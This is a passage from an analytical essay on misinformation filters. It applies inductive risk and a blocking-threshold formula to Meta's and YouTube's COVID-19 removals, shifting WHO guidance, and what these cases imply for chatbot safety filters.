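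Budak and colleagues locate the greatest risk from misinformation among the few people who consume a lot of false and extreme content. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Elsewhere, people may have fewer reliable news outlets, and platforms make less effort to deal with false content. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and dealing with false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States.

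Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist, and several colleagues took the other side in the same journal, *Nature*. Their commentary, quoted in Scientific American, called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. They developed this view in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), where they argued that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviours and that its prevalence is more than negligible "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied".

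Much of the disagreement is about that last condition. Misinformation is rare if the definition covers only fabricated stories and untrustworthy websites, but common if it also includes the *Tribune* article. Duncan Watts co-wrote both the review of exposure and, with Allen and Rand, the Facebook study, and the two findings are consistent. Few people saw outright falsehoods, while a fifth of Facebook's American users saw one true but misleading story. Neither definition does much to support a truth filter, because the narrow one gives the filter little to catch and the broad one makes the problem large by adding content that a filter for falsity cannot block.

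The argument has since moved from how common misinformation is to what it causes. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree with Ecker and his co-authors that nobody should ignore misinformation and that it shapes the form mistaken beliefs take. For example, a parent may believe that vaccines cause autism because that is the story in circulation. But Altay and Mercier think deeper conditions, such as polarisation and widespread mistrust, explain both why people accept the story and why they refuse the vaccine. If so, blocking the story would not prevent most refusals.

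Loomba's trial counts against the strongest version of this view. The two groups should have been equally mistrustful at the start, yet the group that read misinformation became less willing to be vaccinated. But a drop of a few percentage points in stated intention doesn't show how many refusals misinformation causes over months or years, and mistrust may well explain far more of them.

These are all averages, but an operator writing a filter's policy needs to know about particular claims. A falsehood about mixing cleaning products can be rare, have no effect on public opinion and still put someone in hospital. The evidence supports blocking specific dangerous falsehoods much better than it supports blocking misinformation as a general category.

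### Inductive risk

Even when a false claim would clearly be dangerous, someone has to decide how strong the evidence against it must be before the filter acts. More data alone can't settle that question. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence proves one completely, so they have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral judgment.

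In Rudner's factory examples, an inspector should demand very high confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

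Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed that it arises well before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver twice, and each examination produced different tumour counts. In the second, in 1990, seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote.

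If a pathologist classifies every borderline growth as harmless, dioxins will look safer than they are, and regulators may then protect the public too little. Classifying them all as malignant may instead burden industry with unnecessary rules. Even after examining the slide more closely, the pathologist still has to choose between these two risks.

One objection is that scientists should report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it has that value. Many philosophers found this reply hasty. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) respond to Brian MacGillivray, who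 wants to keep values out of risk assessment, by arguing that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs.

In a safety filter, the classifier supplies the score and the operator sets the threshold, which appears to follow the critics' advice. But the people and models that label the filter's training data play a role like that of Douglas's pathologists. If they mark every doubtful medical claim as misinformation, the filter learns to give doubtful claims high scores. An operator who sees a score of 0.8 then can't tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects the labellers' caution.

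The operator also can't stop at a probability, as a scientist perhaps can. The product has to show the answer or withhold it.

### A rule for the threshold

Decision theory makes the trade-off exact. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, given the evidence. Let H be the harm prevented by blocking a false claim, and C the harm done by blocking a true one. Hempel distinguished four outcomes, depending on whether a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis and whether it is true. The filter's four outcomes are similar, and harm results from two of them, allowing a false claim (H) and blocking a true one (C).

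| | The claim is false (probability p) | The claim is true (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks it | no loss | C |
| The filter allows it | H | no loss |

The average loss from blocking is (1 − p) × C, and the average loss from allowing is p × H. Blocking is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, so the filter should block when

**p > C / (C + H).**

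If H is 9 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/10, and the filter should block any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false. If H is 1 and C is 4, the threshold is 4/5, and it should block only claims with more than an 80% chance of being false. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to C.

Consider again the January 2021 claim that COVID-19 vaccines can cause heart inflammation in young men. Suppose two doctors had read the same trials and agreed that the claim had a 70% chance of being false. The first worried most about patients refusing a vaccine that could save their lives, and chose H = 9 and C = 1. The second worried most about a young man ignoring chest pain after his injection because nobody had warned him, and chose H = 1 and C = 4.

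| | Threshold | Average loss from blocking | Average loss from allowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | Block |
| Second doctor | 0.8 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Allow |

The doctors agree on every fact and reach opposite decisions. The claim turned out to be true, but that alone doesn't prove the first doctor reasoned badly, because neither could have known it at the time.

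Values matter much less when the facts are settled. If the chance that 5G spreads COVID-19 is at most one in a thousand, both doctors would block the claim, and so would anyone who thinks blocking a truth is less than 999 times as bad as letting the falsehood through. For a contested claim, p is usually in the middle, where reasonable differences over H and C can decide the outcome. A filter that blocks such a claim enforces somebody's view of which mistake is worse, even if it labels the claim "misinformation".

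Labelling a blocked claim "false" can be wrong. With a threshold of 0.1, a filter would block a claim that has a 20% chance of being false, even though the claim is probably true. Blocking may be sensible if the claim is that two medicines are safe to take together, because a mistake could kill someone and calling a pharmacist is easy. The rule can justify withholding an answer as a precaution, but this does not adjudicate the claim, and the company could not honestly tell the user that it is false.

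An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 also makes a value judgment, perhaps without noticing. The formula gives 0.5 only when H equals C, so GLiGuard's uniform setting would be right only if the two kinds of mistake were equally bad in every category. The filter's score would also have to be a sound estimate of p, and a score for whether text violates a policy may not estimate p at all.

People applying the rule can easily overstate H, which is the harm the block prevents, not the harm the falsehood could do. Suppose a false claim would do 9 units of harm, but two-thirds of the people who meet a refusal find the claim elsewhere and believe it. Blocking then prevents only 3 units, and with C still at 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If nine in ten find it elsewhere, H falls to 0.9 and the threshold passes 0.5. C can grow too, because wrongly blocking a warning does more harm the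 longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

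## What happened when platforms removed COVID-19 claims

Meta had to weigh these two kinds of mistake in January 2020, when scientists knew very little about the new virus. Until then it had removed a false claim only if a local partner with relevant expertise warned that a particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. It had done this with health claims twice, according to its request for advice from the Oversight Board (Meta, 2022). In June 2019 it removed misinformation about the polio vaccine in Pakistan, after deadly attacks on vaccination workers. That December it removed nine hoaxes about vaccines in Samoa during a measles outbreak.

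On January 28, 2020, Meta began removing whole categories of false claims worldwide. The policy covered claims that, during a public health emergency, health authorities such as the World Health Organization (WHO) judged false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

### The list and its exceptions

Meta published a list of specific claims it would remove, rather than a general rule against misinformation, which it called "impossible to precisely define". It pointed out that the facts on a topic can change from day to day, and that people often say false things harmlessly, to exaggerate or joke. By 2022 the list had grown to about 80 claims, including that a skin cream cures COVID-19, that face masks contain "nano worms" and that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs.

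Some of Meta's rules were broad enough to cover true statements. According to Meta's summary, one banned the claim that COVID-19 can spread by anything other than human-to-human transmission. Meta was presumably targeting claims about 5G masts, but in 2020 infected mink had passed the virus to farm workers in Denmark and the Netherlands. Another rule banned the claim that COVID-19 vaccines "kill or seriously harm people". By 2022 American health officials had linked several deaths from blood clots to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. A sensible moderator might have left up a post about either of these rare events, but the wording didn't require it.

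Meta also exempted some posts because of how people phrased them. It allowed obvious jokes, such as a post saying that only Brad Pitt's blood can cure COVID-19, followed by laughing emojis. It allowed a personal story if the post identified the person it was about, made no categorical claim and didn't urge readers to do anything. And it allowed questions and expressions of uncertainty, so a user could ask "Do vaccines cause autism?" but not assert that they do.

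These exemptions made the rule easy to evade, since almost any claim can be rephrased as a question. But they also protected posts that can give early warning of a real side effect. For example, someone whose brother had chest pains after an injection could name him and describe what happened.

The removal rule did not cover true but misleading stories like the *Chicago Tribune*'s report of the doctor's death. But Meta also demoted "shocking stories" about vaccines in users' feeds, including "potentially true events that raise safety concerns". Meta had begun with a narrow rule against dangerous falsehoods, and was now also limiting the reach of some accurate reports because they might put people off vaccination.

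### Twenty-seven million removals

Meta trained classifiers in 19 languages to find likely violations, and also used human moderators and internal escalation teams. Facebook told the British Parliament that it had sent its content reviewers home in March 2020 and had had fewer reviewers working since then. About 35,000 people at the company worked on safety and security, and around half of them reviewed content directly.

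Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, according to the Oversight Board. That is 4.8%, but it isn't an error rate. Meta restored these posts only after an author had appealed and somebody had reviewed the appeal, and it reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. The figure is a product of three others:

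share restored = share appealed × share of appeals reviewed × share of reviewed appeals that succeeded.

Meta did not give the three figures on the right. If authors appealed every removal and Meta reviewed every appeal, its reviewers found a mistake in 4.8% of removals. If authors appealed 20% of removals and Meta reviewed half of those appeals, its reviewers looked at 10% of all removals and reversed 48% of those. Both cases produce 1.3 million restored posts.

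Even a complete review would have missed errors in the list of banned claims. Reviewers had to decide whether a post broke the rule, and under the rule they had to treat every listed claim as false. A post asserting in March 2021 that the virus was man-made broke Meta's rule at the time, so an audit of Meta's enforcement would have counted its removal as correct.

Meta told the Board that it had no general data on the prevalence of COVID-19 misinformation, partly because the definition kept changing, but it did have estimates for short periods. Over three weeks in March 2022, COVID-19 content accounted for 1–2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States. About 0.1% of those COVID-19 views were of content that violated Meta's rules on harmful misinformation, or one or two in every 100,000 views of all posts. Meta had been removing such content for two years by then, so the estimate doesn't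 measure how common it would have been without removals.

There is some evidence of how the software erred, but it comes from labelling posts rather than removing them. Meta used automated systems to find posts about COVID-19 and attach links to reliable information. These systems often labelled irrelevant posts, and Meta said it was a major challenge to tell misleading posts from ones that debunked the same claim. A classifier that confuses the two when removing content deletes posts that correct a false claim as well as posts that make it.

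### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube published more of the figures missing from Meta's account, because in the spring of 2020 it temporarily let its software remove many more videos without human review. Normally, the software flags suspect videos and people check them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers away, the company chose to accept more mistaken removals rather than remove fewer videos.

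Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of removals before and after YouTube shifted away from human moderators. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
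| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Half of the people who appealed in the second quarter won, so YouTube's software was probably less accurate than the last row alone suggests. The true error rate was probably between 1.4% and 50%, because people who know their video broke the rules have less reason to appeal, while many people with a good case don't bother. For 11.4 million removals, that means between about 160,000 and 5.7 million mistakes.

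These figures cover all of YouTube's policies, most of which have nothing to do with disputed facts. The company said it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Raskin (2025), a letter to YouTube's chief executive from the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, quotes a YouTube executive's testimony that the company had removed roughly 200,000 COVID-19 videos between February and October 2020. Even if it had removed all of them between April and June, they would have made up less than 2% of that quarter's removals. The table is therefore good evidence of what happens when software removes videos without the usual human review, but weak evidence of how well software judges medical claims.

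YouTube tried to limit the damage by assigning extra staff to appeals. It also didn't issue strikes for removals that no human had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. A strike is a penalty that can eventually lead to a creator losing their channel.

### The ban on "man-made"

On February 8, 2021, Meta added several claims to the list of those it removed, including the claim that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured". It did so after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that the company revised as its rules changed. Groups, pages and accounts that repeatedly shared the listed claims could also be removed.

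On May 26 Meta lifted the ban after 107 days, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. Rosen's brief notice did not mention restoring posts the company had already removed.

Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, reports that in the meantime eighteen scientists had called for a deeper investigation and President Biden had ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate. The WHO had said that a laboratory origin was very unlikely, but outside scientists objected that it hadn't received enough data or access to judge. No decisive evidence about the virus had appeared since February. The larger change was that well-known scientists were now saying publicly that the question was open, which had arguably been true all along.

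Read literally, Meta's ban on claims that the virus was "man-made" covered only some versions of the laboratory-leak theory. It covered the claim that researchers altered a virus that then escaped, but not the claim that a laboratory collected a natural virus from bats and let it escape through an infected worker.

Many people missed the distinction between claiming that the virus was engineered and claiming that it leaked from a laboratory. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the policy as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory". If a news agency could confuse the two claims, hurried moderators probably did too. A classifier would also have had difficulty separating them, because posts about an accidental leak and posts about an engineered virus use much the same vocabulary. Meta did not say how many posts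 it removed under this rule, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it removed the wrong ones.

The claim also does not seem to have met Meta's requirement of imminent physical harm. Health experts had advised the company to focus on false cures, claims that discourage treatment, bad advice about prevention, and false information about access to care or about the location and severity of an outbreak. That list does not include the origin of the virus, and a person who believes it came from a laboratory can still wear a mask. The most plausible harm was hostility towards people of Asian descent. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, raised this scapegoating in its comments to the Oversight Board. But people who thought the virus came from a food market in Wuhan also blamed Asian Americans, and Meta never banned that theory.

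Experts were still divided about the virus's origin in 2025. That January, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it couldn't rule out a leak because China had not provided data the group had requested. There is more agreement that nobody engineered the virus, which almost all American intelligence agencies had concluded by 2023. The claim that Meta literally banned may therefore be false. But Meta declared the question settled while it was still open, in words that readers took to cover the more plausible theory of an accidental leak.

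Meta also had to change an entry about COVID-19's mortality rate, possibly because the rate itself had changed. In January 2020 the estimated fatality rate was around 2%. Vaccines and the milder Omicron variant later made the disease less deadly, so a statement about the risk of dying could be false in 2020 and true in 2022. With the virus's origin, only people's knowledge changed. A platform that bans claims has to update its list for both kinds of change. Meta's page had no log of revisions, so users couldn't see when the company had added, altered or dropped an entry.

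### Whether removal was proportionate

By July 2022 Meta doubted that it should still be removing these claims and asked the Oversight Board for advice. It argued that reliable information had become much easier to find. The WHO's website had one page about COVID-19 in January 2020 and more than 1,800 by July 2022. Vaccines and Omicron had also made the disease less deadly.

The Board answered in April 2023, applying Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty binds governments, but Meta has promised to respect it. Under Article 19, a restriction on expression must have a clear rule and a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim.

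The Board left Meta to ensure that each of the 80 entries was clear, and it readily accepted public health as a legitimate aim. It found removal necessary and proportionate for as long as the WHO's emergency declaration lasted, because the disease was lethal and unpredictable, the rule covered only claims that were both false and likely to cause harm, and the Board doubted that milder measures could handle the volume of posts.

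Meta's refusal to vary the rule by country also strongly influenced the Board. In high-income countries, 80% of people had received at least one vaccine dose by mid-2022, compared with 13% in low-income countries. Relaxing the rule worldwide to suit Americans would also have relaxed it in Haiti, where fewer than 5% of people had completed their first course of vaccination by February 2023. The Board thought such a change could do the most harm to people with the weakest health systems and the fewest reliable sources of information.

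In the threshold rule, this argument concerns H, the harm that blocking prevents. H is large when people have nowhere else to learn that a claim is false. It shrinks as vaccines and good information spread, so the threshold for removal should rise even if the evidence about the claim hasn't changed. The Board reached a similar conclusion without the formula. It said exceptional measures "must be temporary" and told Meta to reassess every claim on the list, with input from scientists who disagreed with the official view.

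The Board's reasoning is weak on the burden of proof. Meta had not asked health authorities to reassess the claims, and it gave only partial answers to 10 of the Board's 50 questions, including some about its research on which measures worked. The Board decided it could not recommend a change until Meta had done this work. But under Article 19, whoever restricts speech must show that the restriction is necessary, so the lack of evidence should have counted against removal. The opinion was a compromise, and the Board acknowledged that it might not represent every member's view.

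The evidence that removal worked was also thin. Experts told the Board that the quantity of misinformation fell substantially once Meta began removing it. But Broniatowski and colleagues found that antivaccine posts can become much scarcer without a clear fall in engagement.

In two earlier cases, the Board had to judge whether a post was likely to cause harm, which meant predicting what readers would do after seeing it. That is much harder to check than whether a drug works. In January 2021, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a French post that called the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, taken with an antibiotic, a cure for COVID-19. People in France couldn't get the drugs without a prescription, so the Board questioned how the post would lead to imminent harm. Meta restored the post but kept its rule, arguing that people who believe in a cure take fewer precautions. That August, the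 Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave up a post in which a Brazilian medical council called lockdowns ineffective. The council had recommended other precautions, including distancing, and the Board thought the post didn't meet the standard for imminent harm.

### How the rules ended

The WHO declared the emergency over on May 5, 2023, two weeks after the Board published its opinion. Because the Board's recommendation had assumed a continuing emergency, Meta decided not to review the 80 claims individually, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. In June it stopped applying the rules globally, as an update to Clegg (2022), *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, records. In countries that still had a declared emergency, it would continue to remove listed claims, but only if somebody brought the post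 to its attention.

As a result, Meta never counted how many of the 80 entries had held up, which would have been the most useful audit for judging the whole experiment. It did agree to explain on its help page that "false" meant false according to the best available evidence when it last re-evaluated the policy. This definition is more honest than those in most misinformation policies because it makes clear that the judgment reflects the evidence at a particular time.

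In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. PolitiFact, one of the partners, pointed out that fact-checkers had never been able to remove anything from Meta's platforms. They rated posts, and Meta labelled and demoted the ones they rated false. Meta replaced the partnerships with Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with one another find them helpful.

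Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep fact-checking alongside Community Notes, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026). Meta's US figures are hard to interpret. According to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), 1.4 million contributors had produced just over 50,000 published notes, or 0.036 per contributor. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure whether the notes changed anyone's mind.

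YouTube had retired its separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024 (Deseret News, 2025), although its general policy on medical misinformation still applies. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators who had lost their channels under the old COVID-19 and election rules could return. Under YouTube's pilot programme, a creator can apply for a new channel a year after losing the old one, but doesn't get back the old subscribers or videos. The creator may re-upload any videos that meet the current rules.

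Alphabet also accused the Biden administration of pressing it to remove COVID-19 videos that broke none of its rules, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. Raskin replied that none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee interviewed had described coercion. Neither account is conclusive. Alphabet's letter was unsworn, and the company settled a lawsuit by President Trump for $24.5 million within days of sending it. Several employees said only that they couldn't recall any threats. YouTube began removing COVID-19 videos in February 2020 and extended its rules to vaccine claims that October, both during Trump's first term, so pressure from Biden's officials cannot explain how the policy started.

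### From platforms to chatbots

A chatbot's filter normally works the way YouTube did in the spring of 2020. It has to decide within a fraction of a second, so nobody can review an answer before the filter blocks it. At YouTube, reviewers normally cleared millions of wrongly flagged videos every quarter. A misinformation category needs human review more than most, because its errors are harder to spot than a mislabelled joke or dare.

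Meta's difficulties with wording also apply to automated filters, and may be worse for them. Meta had a written list of specific claims, a health authority's verdict on each, and moderators with detailed guidelines, yet it still had to change at least two entries. The AEGIS2.0 filter had only a category name. Meta's rule also depended on an emergency that eventually ended, whereas none of the published filter categories described earlier has an end date.

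The free speech argument applies less well to chatbots, because blocking a chatbot's answer doesn't silence a person, as Meta did when it removed a post. People who repeatedly broke Meta's rules could also lose their accounts. C, the harm of blocking a true claim, is therefore smaller for chatbots in that respect, but not zero. The user still loses an answer that may be true, and Article 19 also protects the right to seek and receive information.

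Blocking a user's question is more serious than blocking a chatbot's answer, because the user wrote it. Even during the COVID-19 emergency, Meta let people ask whether vaccines cause autism. A filter that checks users' messages for misinformation may block that question before the chatbot can explain that vaccines don't cause autism. An operator who allows this is stricter with private questions than Meta was with public posts.

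The Board's main reason for accepting removal is also weaker for chatbots. It doubted that fact-checkers and labels could keep up with millions of posts that Meta hadn't written and couldn't edit. An AI company can change its own chatbot's answers so that they express doubt or give both sides of a dispute. Under the Board's test, the company would have to explain why that wasn't enough before it blocked an answer.

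False claims also spread differently through chatbots than through social media. A Facebook post can reach millions of people within days, and one reason to remove it is to stop the spread. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, but the chatbot may repeat the same error to everyone who asks. The pandemic figures don't measure the harm this does, because Meta and YouTube were counting posts and videos. Outsiders also wouldn't easily notice if a filter made the mistake that Meta made about the virus's origin. Meta's ban was public, so scientists and journalists could argue against it until the company lifted it. A filter that blocked the same claim in private conversations might never face that criticism.

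## How scientific consensus changes and filters fall behind

Meta relied on health authorities to decide which claims were false, and the authorities sometimes changed their minds. In March 2020 the World Health Organization denied that COVID-19 was airborne, and it did not describe the virus's spread that way until December 2021. Officials reversed their advice on masks much faster.

### "NOT airborne"

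On March 28, 2020, the WHO posted on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". In a graphic headed "FACT CHECK", it said the droplets from a cough or sneeze are too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to stay a metre apart and disinfect surfaces.

The WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief dated one day later, is more cautious. An analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had reported no airborne transmission, but the WHO thought it might occur during hospital procedures such as intubation. It also noted that the American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients. A filter that enforced the slogan would not have reflected these caveats.

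Scientists who study airborne particles objected almost at once. The physicist Lidia Morawska gathered a group that emailed senior WHO officials on April 1 and joined a video conference with the agency two days later, according to Medical Brief, a health news site. The WHO then changed its position in small steps, listed in the timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads*.

| Date | The WHO's public position |
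|---|---|
| February 23, 2020 | The virus spreads through droplets and contaminated surfaces |
| March 28, 2020 | It is not airborne |
| July 9, 2020 | Short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| October 20, 2020 | Aerosol transmission can occur in such rooms |
| April 30, 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended or travel farther than a metre |
| December 23, 2021 | First use of the word "airborne" |

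The change took 635 days, and it is hard to say on which day a person labelling training data should have switched the verdict. The study *COVID-19 Health Beliefs Regarding Mask Wearing and Vaccinations on Twitter* dates the WHO's acceptance of airborne spread to July 9, 2020. But that week a WHO official called the evidence "not definitive" (KPBS, 2020), and in its July 9 brief the WHO only declined to rule out airborne spread.

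The dispute was partly about the meaning of "airborne". In its March brief, the WHO reserved the term for particles smaller than about five micrometres that can stay in the air for long periods and infect people more than a metre away. The WHO (2024) later consulted experts from many disciplines and acknowledged that they had used the term differently. It dropped the size limit and now counts inhaling infectious particles at any distance as airborne transmission, though some of the experts still disagree about the terms. The slogan was wrong under either definition, because the WHO eventually accepted long-range spread too.

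People also dispute how much damage the slogan did. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concludes that Britain's early infection-control guidance was flawed because it failed to consider the extent of aerosol spread. Dale Fisher, a doctor who chaired the steering committee of a WHO outbreak network, told *Nature* that he didn't think confusion over the word had a defining impact on the pandemic. Both could be right, because bad guidance can endanger nurses without changing the course of a pandemic.

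The four-question test for policy writers would have kept a filter from ruling on this dispute. "Airborne" had no single meaning, and a writer who consulted both aerosol physicists and infection-control doctors would have heard them disagree, though one who asked only the WHO would have been given a fact check and missed the disagreement.

### Masks

On February 27, 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told its Facebook followers that only health workers treating COVID-19 patients, people sick with the disease and some carers needed masks, according to *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*. Two days later the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He argued that masks did not protect the public, and also that health workers would be at risk if they couldn't get them. The second argument is about supply and would hold even if masks worked for everyone.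 (The study of tweets dates his message to June 3, two months after the official advice had changed. A slip like that in a training set could attach the wrong verdict to a claim.)

On April 3 the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people couldn't easily keep apart. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, as *Narratives, masks and COVID-19* recounts. *Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage as a Preventive Measure* (van der Linden and Savoie, 2020) calls the new guidance one of the most significant policy reversals of the pandemic up to then. The WHO changed its advice for the public on June 5.

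Governments had disagreed throughout. *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public* compares the advice in the countries and regions with the most confirmed cases in early March. By March 30, Austria was the only one to have joined those in Asia and the Middle East that recommended masks in public. A worldwide filter that took either side would have contradicted at least one country's health ministry.

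The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (June 2020) is unusually explicit about the role of values. It recommends that clinical staff in areas with community transmission wear masks for their whole shift, while acknowledging that no study had tested whether this prevented COVID-19. The WHO's advisers thought the wish to prevent infections might outweigh both the discomfort and the lack of evidence, which illustrates Rudner's point about inductive risk.

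The size of masks' effect was contested before officials reversed their advice, and later trials have not settled it. *Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in 600 Bangladeshi villages with about 340,000 adults. Promoting masks raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic infections, confirmed by blood tests, by about 9%. In a 2023 review, Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, estimated that promoting masks in the community probably made little or no difference to respiratory illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then warned readers not to conclude that masks don't work, because the results were inconclusive.

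### Rejections that held

Many claims that were rejected early on are still rejected. No evidence has since emerged that 5G spreads the virus or that face masks contain "nano worms". Ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, did look promising at first. In April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it suppressed the virus in laboratory cells. Some small clinical studies then seemed to show large benefits, but in July 2021 a preprint server withdrew one of the most influential, from Egypt, over concerns about its data.

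Large randomised trials of ivermectin found no such benefit. In *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (Reis, Silva and colleagues, 2022), 1,358 Brazilian outpatients received either ivermectin or a placebo. Of those on ivermectin, 14.7% went into hospital or had a long emergency visit, compared with 16.3% on the placebo. The uncertainty range ran from a 30% reduction in risk to a 16% increase. An American trial with about 1,600 patients found a median recovery time of 12 days with the drug and 13 without it, a difference too uncertain to count as a benefit.

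The malaria drug hydroxychloroquine also failed as a Covid-19 treatment. American regulators authorised it for some hospital patients on March 28, 2020, and withdrew the authorisation in June. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 27% of hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received usual care.

Hindsight can make a filter's decision look better justified than it was. In March 2021 the WHO called the evidence on ivermectin inconclusive and advised using the drug only in trials. A filter would have been right to block "ivermectin cures COVID-19" because the evidence didn't support that claim. But "ivermectin may help" described a hypothesis that researchers were still testing. Blocking it would have treated an open question as settled, even though the trials later failed to show that the drug helped.

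### How often accepted findings fall

These examples are famous, so they can't show how often accepted findings are overturned. The best figures come from medicine, where researchers sometimes retest treatments already in use.

In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005) examined 49 clinical studies published between 1990 and 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times. He compared them with later studies that were larger or better designed. Forty-five of the originals had reported that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted 7 of these (16%), found weaker effects for another 7 and confirmed 20 (44%). The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Later research contradicted or found weaker effects for 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies, but only 9 of the 39 randomised trials. For example, observational studies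 had suggested that hormone therapy protected older women's hearts, but randomised trials found that it didn't.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covers the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. In 146 of those (40%), the practice turned out to be worse than, or no better than, a simpler or older alternative. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

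In *A Comprehensive Review of Randomized Clinical Trials in Three Medical Journals Reveals 396 Medical Reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search to three leading journals and found 396 reversals among just over 3,000 trials, or about 13%. That is a share of all trials, including trials of new treatments, which can't reverse an established practice. Calculated in a similar way, the earlier study's figure is 146 out of 1,344, or 11%, so medicine had not become three times as reliable since then.

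Researchers don't choose what to retest at random, so neither percentage is the chance that an accepted practice is wrong. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, 50 of which don't work. Researchers retest 100, mostly ones that already look doubtful, and these include 40 of the 50 failures. Then 40% of the retests end in a reversal, although only 5% of all the practices don't work. Journals may raise the published percentage further, since a trial that overturns standard care is more newsworthy than one that supports it. But some practices that nobody has retested may also be useless, so the true rate is unknown.

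Knowledge can also go out of date without being reversed outright. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews of medical evidence published between 1995 and 2005. It looked for new findings important enough to require an update, such as a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or a newly discovered harm. Such findings appeared for 57 of the reviews. The median time until one appeared was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews needed an update within two years, and 7% already needed one when they were published.

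If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, the median implies that

share out of date after *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/5.5).

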